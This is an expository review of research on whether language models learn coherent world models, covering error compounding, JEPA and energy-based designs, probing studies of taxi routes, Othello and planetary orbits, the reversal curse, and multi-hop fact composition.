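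Breaking a task into pieces can also stop errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent and sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes. If each vote is independently wrong one time in 1,000 and the winner needs a lead of three, a wrong move wins about (0.001/0.999)³ of the time, or once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 0.1%. The reliability came from the surrounding program, which divided up the task and took the votes, rather than from a more consistent language model. This is close to what Marcus recommends.

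### Predicting states instead of words

LeCun's own remedy is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns what the system has observed into a representation s_x, and another turns what happens next into s_y. A predictor P then tries to get from one to the other, and training reduces

D(s_y, P(s_x, a, z))

where D measures the difference between two representations, a is the action the system takes, and z stands for whatever the observation leaves uncertain. A generative video model has to predict every leaf on a tree beside the road. A JEPA can ignore the leaves and predict only where the cars will be. The obvious way to cheat is to give every scene the same representation, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Developers prevent this by also rewarding the encoders for keeping information about their inputs.

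Before acting, the system would generate several possible sequences of actions, predict the state each would lead to, and choose the one that best meets its objective. It would plan at several levels. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to go to the airport and a lower level plans how to get a taxi. Every decision would use the same predicted state, the shared framework that critics say language models lack.

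LeCun's case against generative models is weaker for language than for video. He grants in the lecture that generative prediction works for text, which already leaves out most irrelevant detail. Errors can also compound in a JEPA, because it plans by feeding each predicted state back into the predictor. If each prediction has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n are right is again (1 − e)ⁿ. Planning at an abstract level helps mainly by reducing n. The lecture's results come from image recognition, so they do not show whether a JEPA would answer questions more consistently.

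### A world model that scores situations

LeCun also recommends energy-based models, which give a low number, the energy, to combinations that fit together and a high number to those that do not. Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, combined one with a language model on a small scale. The energy-based part has about 31,000 weights and learned from some 53,000 profiles of people who had reviewed smartphones on Amazon, covering things like brand, price range and rating. With a single hidden layer, its energy function would be

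E(v, h) = −vᵀWh − bᵀv − cᵀh

Here v lists the features of a profile, h is the hidden state, and W, b and c are learned weights. Profiles with lower energy are more probable. An adapter converts the hidden state into input for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which generates the review. Niimi kept GPT-2's weights fixed, so any knowledge of the phone market in the reviews had to come through the adapter.

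The energy-based part learned some real regularities. Moving Apple phones from the middle price range to the lowest raised the energy by 7.4%, but the same change lowered it by 1% for minor brands, which often sell cheap phones. The full system also predicted real reviews somewhat better than one that fed the profile straight to the adapter, with an average error per token of 3.32 compared with 3.52.

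This is a modest gain, and the design leaves two gaps. The energy reflects how common a combination is, so a rare but genuine bargain looks incoherent. It also scores the profile, not the finished text. For a refurbished iPhone with five stars, the world model's profile was coherent, but the language model wrote a glowing review that advised against the phone for anyone "looking for a refurbished phone". Separating the two models makes the world model easier to inspect but does not ensure that the text fits the profile.

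The difference between energy-based and ordinary language models is also smaller than it sounds. LeCun points out that probabilistic models are a special case of energy-based ones, since the negative logarithm of a probability can serve as an energy. A language model therefore already scores whole texts, but it scores them by how likely they are, so a false statement can score well if it is popular.

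### Solvers that reconcile answers

A logic solver changes a model's answers directly. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early system of this kind, stored a model's answers in a separate memory and changed some of them when they broke a stated rule. The solver looks for the set of changes that removes every conflict with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty for changing an answer is larger the more confident the model was in it. For an answer held with probability p, one possible penalty is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

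Suppose the rule is that every fish has gills, and a model assigns a probability of 95% to a trout being a fish and 60% to it having no gills. The penalty is 2.94 for rejecting the first answer and 0.41 for rejecting the second, so the solver rejects the second and outputs that trout have gills. If the model assigns 90% to a whale being a fish and 60% to it having no gills, the penalties are 2.20 and 0.41, and the solver replaces the true answer that whales have no gills with a false one. Both results are consistent, but their accuracy depends on the rules and probabilities the solver receives. The solver also does not change the network, so the same conflict can return in any answer that does not pass through the solver.

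### What a proof checker guarantees

The strictest tool of this kind is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts only steps that follow from the axioms, definitions or earlier results. If it rejects a model's step, the model gets that feedback immediately and can try another. Miranda points out that the compounding argument assumes errors are permanent, which is no longer true when the model can correct them this way.

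In his 2024 lecture, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version for the proof assistant Lean. The conjecture had been a central open problem in computer science. It implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

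Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they meant. Lean also checks only the finished proof, not the process that found it. If a network makes 1,000 attempts that contradict one another and one is valid, Lean accepts it, and the proof is as sound as any other.

However, luck cannot explain such a success. If a proof had 1,000 steps and ten plausible choices at each, random search would almost never find it, so the network must have chosen good steps far more often than chance would. That is strong evidence of mathematical skill, but it could come from one coherent understanding or from a very large stock of partial methods, with Lean discarding the cases where they conflict. Most tasks people give language models have no equivalent of Lean, because nobody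 has written down the rules that a sound medical opinion or a fair summary must follow.

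## Whether models recover the law behind their data

People know the exact rules behind a planet's orbit or a route through a city, unlike those behind a medical opinion. Researchers can therefore train a network on data that follow a known law and check whether it learned the law or only how to reproduce its results. The first such experiments, in 2024 and 2025, suggested that transformers can predict almost perfectly without learning the law. Work from 2026 has overturned part of that conclusion and shown that fairly small design choices affect which law a network learns.

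### Two routes to one intersection

A common test of a world model counts how many of a network's predicted moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) shows that a high score doesn't require any information about the state of the game. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

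Their alternative relies on the fact that a position determines which sequences of moves can follow it. A network with a correct map should therefore allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection. If two routes end in different positions, some continuation is legal after only one of them, although the difference may not appear until many moves later.

Each half of this reasoning gives a test. A network "allows" a continuation if it assigns every move in it a probability above a threshold, here 1%. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network passes if it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different situations, where some continuations are valid after only one route. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network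 also allows after only that route. Precision is the share of continuations the network allows after only one route that are in fact valid after only that route.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on Manhattan driving directions based on taxi records. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NE, E. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's predicted turn with a random legal one.

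| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

They then tried to draw the map implied by the routes a network produced. Their program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false one only when a route could not be drawn without it. For the network trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the program drew a map much closer to Manhattan's.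 They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

The evidence for this is strong for the networks trained on shortest routes, which one detour in ten was enough to defeat. It is weaker for the network behind the impossible map, which coped well with detours. The compression test is also severe. It samples 30 continuations, and a single rejection is enough to fail a pair of routes. If a network wrongly rejected 2.3% of continuations, independently of one another, it would pass with probability

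0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

which is the score of the random-walk network.

### Losing the place on a correct map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of a transformer trained on these random walks and found an accurate map. They could detect from the activations whether the taxi was at a given intersection, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the network used this information, they edited the activations to move the taxi's apparent position to another intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead. They could also predict from the activations where a turn would lead, and were correct for 89% of the streets they tested.

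The network made mistakes when it lost track of the taxi's position on this map. It represents about 4,500 intersections in activations of 1,600 numbers, so the intersections' directions cannot all be at right angles, and a signal for one partly activates others. Researchers call this overlap superposition. When the signal for the current position is weak, another intersection can become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest late in trips, when the destination was still far away. Such moments made up 5.4% of the map-drawing test but only 0.1% of the training data.

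The same weakness explains much of the poor compression score. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection. The failures arose later, when the continuations led into long and unusual trips. Adding a stronger signal for the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harsher detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn three times out of four, success rose only from 63% to 72%.

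The random-walk network has something close to a correct rule with a noisy readout, although tests of its outputs alone made it look like a patchwork. The method that identified 99.6% of intersections in this network identified only 13% in the one trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on altered shortest routes. An efficient route seldom shows what lies down a side street or how to get back after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues had seen the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed their tests and one trained on artificial games did well.

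The training objective also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several tokens at once get better compression and detour scores on the taxi task. Beckmann and colleagues found the clearest representation of streets in a network trained to predict its own next internal state, the method introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025).

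### What a network assumes in a new task

The taxi tests stay close to the networks' training task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a network learns a new task from a few examples. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so every learner must favour some rules over others. This tendency is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned a law should favour rules that depend on the quantities in that law.

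The inductive bias probe measures this with invented tasks. In the simplest case, a counter moves along a line of five positions, and the network sees only the moves: left, right or stay. The researchers assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each labelled with the 0 or 1 assigned to the position where its moves end, and record the copy's answers for new sequences. After doing this for 100 random assignments, they compare the answers for pairs of sequences:

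respecting state = Pr(same answer | same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr(same answer | different positions)

Both scores are rescaled so that an uninformative network gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The probe needs two scores because a network that always outputs 1 would respect state perfectly but not distinguish anything.

Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with four networks that carry a running summary from each token to the next: a basic recurrent network (RNN), a long short-term memory network (LSTM), and two versions of a newer design called Mamba. After pretraining on sequences of moves, all five models made only legal predictions on the line and at least 99% legal predictions in Othello, but their inductive biases differed much more.

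| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The results on the line task support the view that the transformer architecture is an obstacle. Every move in that task updates a position, which suits a model that keeps a running summary, and the transformer does not have one built in. But the ranking was different in Othello, where the transformer scored best on respecting state and the LSTM scored worst on both measures.

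The Othello scores are also hard to interpret. A transformer with random weights, fine-tuned on the same invented tasks, scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pretraining improved neither score. But when the researchers trained both transformers on a more natural task, judging whether the board had more black or white discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned something useful for a new task.

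The networks tended to err by merging states that allow the same next moves. On the line, the counter can go left, go right or stay from any of the three middle positions, so predicting the next legal move doesn't require telling them apart. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they did not. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the correct one.

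Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need. The taxi network suggests a more favourable reading. It also represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but still distinguishes them. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this similarity limits the harm when the network confuses two intersections, because a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

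### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as the path of a falling object.

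Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The transformer predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A baseline that assumes every planet stays where it is would score about 0.998 one step ahead, but the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

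The network still had a poor inductive bias toward the quantities in Newtonian mechanics. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits. Its force predictions at the other points were badly wrong.

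In a larger version, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They took five samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies, and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Each sample gave a different formula. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so it could have found the law from the model's predictions too.

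Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were random draws from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network, which cannot have switched laws between draws. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions well. The result still shows that the network failed to apply Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses a collection of separate laws.

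Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and attributed the failure to fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on the network predicted the force in unfamiliar systems with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained a single star mass, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range. Fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but left that of mass intact. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a formula with a 1/r² term plus a remainder that is not part of Newton's law.

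These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. The probe shows that much of the information needed to compute the force was present in the network, but not that the network used it to predict orbits. If a little training on a new task erases that information, the network is not using it to learn that task, which is what Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe was designed to detect. This loss is a concern for anyone who plans to fine-tune a model, but the probe for force information is better evidence of what pretraining taught the model.

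### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Each bin is a separate token whose representation starts out random, so the network has to learn from data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space. In the trained network from the 2025 study, the best linear readout recovered a bin's coordinate from its token representation with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Since the force depends on distance, a distorted representation of space makes the law hard to learn. Later layers may correct some of the distortion, which would explain why Internò and colleagues could read the force from a layer deep in the network.

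To see what such a map requires, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves. For V bins and D training tokens, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Enlarging the token representations beyond eight dimensions hardly helped. At 7,000 bins, adding data also eventually helped less and less, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

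A network can also work with the coordinates directly, as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that errors were the reason. When a network uses its own predictions as input, small mistakes grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Bins limit the problem by rounding every prediction to a permitted value. The remedy was to add noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target:

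loss = Σ ‖r_{i+1} − f(r_i + σε_i, …, r_0 + σε_0)‖²

Here r_i is the position at step i, f is the network, ε_i is random noise and σ sets its size. The network learns to return to the right path from slightly wrong inputs. LeCun's argument about compounding errors leaves out this ability to recover. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins for every amount of training data tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, and the 2025 study had plentiful data.

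The networks now predicted well, but what they had learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position as

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GM Δt² · r_t / ‖r_t‖³

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term is the sun's pull. Two positions are enough, and earlier ones add nothing. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to the past and extend the curve.

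Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for both solutions. The probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from the network with a context of two positions, compared with about 0.9 from the one with a context of 100. The pattern reversed for the quantities that describe an ellipse, which are the lengths of its axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The probes recovered these with an R² of about 0.998 from the long-context network and about 0.9 from the short-context one. The long-context network also predicted positions far ahead more accurately, because its ellipse is based on many observations. The short-context network has only two positions from which to estimate the planet's speed and direction, so a small error in either position distorts the estimate.

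Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force both correctly describe a single planet's orbit. Someone who probed the long-context network only for forces would find an imperfect match and might conclude that it had no coherent account of the orbit, even though it had Kepler's almost exactly. A test for one framework can therefore miss another that the network uses consistently. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe works only for a world model that the researcher has specified. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, which were trained on much simpler data, so the original transformer may still have used something less orderly.

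### What the designers supplied

The simpler data also matter for the repair. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet around a fixed sun, with the same time step and value of GM for every orbit. In the 2025 data, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the Sun. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, but inferring the star's mass takes at least a third position, to show how fast the velocity is changing. A context of two positions would therefore not work unchanged on the original problem.

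The R² of 0.999 for force is also less impressive than it looks. Rearranging the equation for the next position shows that the sun's pull is roughly a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. A network that predicts accurately from two positions already holds everything in that sum, so a linear probe could find the force even if the network never represented it separately. Li and colleagues would not call such a quantity emergent, because the task requires the network to hold it. The ellipse in the long-context network is more surprising, although the researchers did not edit it to see whether the predictions changed.

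Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction and added physics in other ways. In one version, the network also had to output the planet's angular momentum during training,

L = μ(x v_y − y v_x)

where x and y give the planet's position relative to the star, v_x and v_y its velocity, and μ depends on the two masses. This quantity stays constant along an orbit. Over three training runs, the extra task reduced the average squared error in position over 128 steps from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². In a comparison over five runs, it beat plain training every time, but it beat a similar extra task, based on a quantity that changes along the orbit, only three times. Conservation may not be the main reason it helped.

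More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. Another change gave the network a component that computes how the bodies move relative to one another. This network's position error was about two thirds lower than that of a network using the same relative coordinates without the component, but the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more. Similarly, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that some systems that learn to control simple machines, such as a pendulum, earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon departed from what actually happened.

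Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on a small number of force labels, much as Vafa and colleagues had done. The best version used relative coordinates and an objective that links changes in the network's representation of a planet to the planet's movement. It raised the average agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is exact. This is a clear gain, but it comes from one training run, and the result is still far from Newton's law.

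All these designers knew the law in advance. Christou and colleagues computed angular momentum from the simulator's masses and velocities. Liu and colleagues describe smoothness and locality as general assumptions that require little knowledge of the particular law, which is fair, since they hold for much of physics. But choosing a context of two rather than 100 required more knowledge of the law. The longer context gave better predictions, so a designer who did not know Newton's law and judged by accuracy alone would have chosen the network that learned Kepler's ellipses.

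## Whether a fact is stored once and used everywhere

A language model has to learn millions of facts one by one, such as who wrote a particular book or where a person was born, because they can't be worked out from a general rule. If it stored each fact once, where all its later computation could use it, it could name the author when given the book or the book when given the author, combine the fact with others, and use it in any language it knows. Models often fail at one of these tasks, and when they succeed, they may be relying on several copies of the same fact.

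### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. Some facts put the description before the name, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given these descriptions and asked for the names, but 0.1% of the time when given the names and asked for the descriptions. Other facts put the name first. Given one of those descriptions, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. A larger data set and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

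People usually summarise the reversal curse as a model learning "A is B" but failing on "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid statement. A fair test uses a proper inverse, such as "B's child is A" for "A's parent is B".

Next-token training explains much of the failure. On the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training raises

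P(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

It does this by changing how the network processes "Tom Cruise" so that his mother's name comes out. The reverse question depends on a different probability,

P(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is)

and the sentence gives the network no practice at producing his name from hers, because his name comes first. Bayes' rule could in principle derive one probability from the other, but the network would have to compare every possible son, and training does not reward it for doing so.

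In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation with masked training, in which a network fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Networks trained this way could often answer reversed questions. When the researchers hid other parts of the sentence but never the name that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets. A network seems to learn the reverse only if training makes it predict that name.

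The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 could then reverse it. Attention can find "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in the prompt and copy the name beside it, whichever name comes first. The model can therefore follow the rule for reversing a fact, but does not apply it to facts stored in its weights.

The effect is weaker for real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They could not inspect its training data, which probably name most of these celebrities before their parents. A model can learn both directions if it reads both, but Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens are not enough, because a few facts are very common in text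 and most are rare. If each mention of a fact has a 10% chance of being in reverse order, a fact with 50 mentions has a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of never appearing in reverse, while a fact with three mentions has a 73% chance (0.9³).

The reversal curse persists in recent small models. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B still scored near 0% on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training, although the training data gave many other facts in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the training data raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50%, so the transformer design does not rule out reversal. Neither experiment used a frontier model. Frontier models are trained on more facts in both orders, which would hide the problem for famous people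 without removing its cause.

### One fact or two

Masked training can improve a network's accuracy on reversed facts without giving it a single record that works in both directions. It raised Gemma's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities to 45%. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's activations when it answered a question and when it answered the reverse. If both answers came from one record, the activations should be more alike than those for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A linear probe also could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts.

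The researchers conclude that the network probably stores the two directions as separate entries. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they measured the activations just as the network was about to produce two different names, which would make the activations differ even if both names came from one record. The probe would also miss a nonlinear link between them. Still, the result shows why correct answers in both directions are weak evidence that a fact is stored once, since a network that learns "A's mother is B" and "B's son is A" as separate facts will also answer both correctly.

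### Why two known facts may not combine

Where a model stores a fact also matters when a question needs two facts. To complete "The author of *Frankenstein* was born in" without writing anything else first, a model has to retrieve Mary Shelley's name and then her birthplace. A transformer processes its layers in order, so if the early layers retrieve her name, only later layers can use it to look up where she was born.

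The model may have learned Mary Shelley's birthplace from sentences that contain her name. The early layers can look up the fact when her name is in the input, so training may store it only there. If her name is instead computed in the middle layers, the layers that store her birthplace have already run. They run again at the next word, but attention in those layers can read only what the early layers produced at earlier words, which does not yet include her name. The model then fails to combine the two facts, although it can answer a separate question about each.

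Wang, Yue and colleagues reproduced this failure in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024). They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the model on all 40,000 facts. The training data also included 273,600 two-step combinations built from only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% appeared only on their own.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new combinations of the 95% of facts it had already seen combined. After about 50 times as much training, it could answer nearly all of them, which is another case of grokking. But even after two million steps, it never combined the facts it had seen only alone. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but failed in the same way.

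By tracing which activations affected the answer, the researchers found that layers up to the fifth retrieved the intermediate entity and later layers retrieved the answer. The later layers needed their own copy of every fact they used. This still takes much less storage than memorizing every combination:

memorizing: 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 facts

two-step method: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 facts

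The saving explains why long training favours the two-step method. It also explains the failure, because copying a fact into the later layers does not help the network if no training example uses the fact there. So even the general solution stores many facts twice.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the two roles a fact can play separately. In the *Frankenstein* example, the network could eventually combine the two facts if it had seen the author fact only on its own, but not if it had seen the birthplace fact only on its own. They also replaced the network's internal state for an intermediate entity with the state it formed when it reached the same entity from a different fact. After enough training, the network usually still gave the right answer, so it had come to represent an entity in much the same way whichever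 fact led to it.

The later layers had learned to output an answer but not to look one up. On single-fact questions, the answer was already present by layer 5, and a linear function could reproduce almost everything the remaining layers did. When Zhang and colleagues trained only these later layers on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, the network became much better at the combinations it had failed. Running the same layers twice also helped, since the second pass can use facts stored in the early layers. Sharing layers may not fully solve the problem, because *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that networks of this kind did not always apply the learned method to new facts.

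Wang and colleagues' network did much better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older, even for people whose ages had appeared only as single facts. It could retrieve both ages at once in the early layers and compare them in later layers, so it needed only one copy of each age. In a harder version, the training data left out the attributes of some entities and gave only comparisons between them and others. The network worked out most of the missing values internally and correctly compared 99.3% of pairs. This is good evidence that a transformer can build a single internal account from scattered facts when the task suits the order of its layers.

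### Two-step questions in current models

Commercial models are harder to test because their training data may have included the answer alongside the name in the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States just because she is American. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

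Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two newly learned invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The layer-order account may explain why. Pretraining text uses real facts in many combinations, so a model may store them in later layers too, while fine-tuning on isolated statements does not reward storing new facts there.

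*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* asks questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

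The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because the tester could not turn off the model's reasoning and had to discard answers that visibly contained any. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute.

The same tests show a contrast much like that between comparison and composition in Wang and colleagues' network. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can recall two numbers in parallel, but it can look up the element only after it has the sum.

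GPT-6 Astra can link more facts in sequence than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes 24 informal prompts, one of which asks for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra got this right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt replaced "Belgrade" with a description of it as the last national capital down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When the prompt also used Einstein's birthplace to describe the Danube, Astra scored 20%. The tester suggests that Astra benefits from running the same layers more than once, a design that Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) also describes. A model with more copies of each fact could produce the same results, so they show that Astra has better access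 to facts but not that it stores each one once.

Some models have not learned to chain two facts, even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave base models with up to eight billion parameters the birth years of three people, along with three sentences linking other people to them, such as that Bob and Ann share a birth year. The models then had to supply Bob's birth year. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two and three steps perfectly when the prompt included repeated tables of the relevant facts.

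### Changing one fact

Copies also matter when a fact changes. Developers can edit a single fact by altering a few of a model's weights. If someone changed a person's birthplace in only the early layers of Wang and colleagues' network, the network would give the new birthplace when asked directly but use the old one in two-step questions, because its later layers would still hold the old one. Wang and colleagues link this redundant storage to the difficulty of spreading updates through real models.

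Two studies of older models tested whether editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that edited models could recall a new fact but failed badly on multi-step questions that depended on it. Cohen and colleagues tested a wider range of consequences and got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. An edited model may fail because it already couldn't combine the two facts a question requires, rather than because an old copy of the edited fact survives. A surviving copy is a more likely cause if the model gives the answer that followed from the old fact.

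### The same mistake in several languages

A model that answers correctly in both English and French might have one record of the fact or two correct ones. Mistakes are more informative because, if a model erred independently in each language and chose among ten equally likely wrong answers, its errors on the same question would match only 10% of the time.

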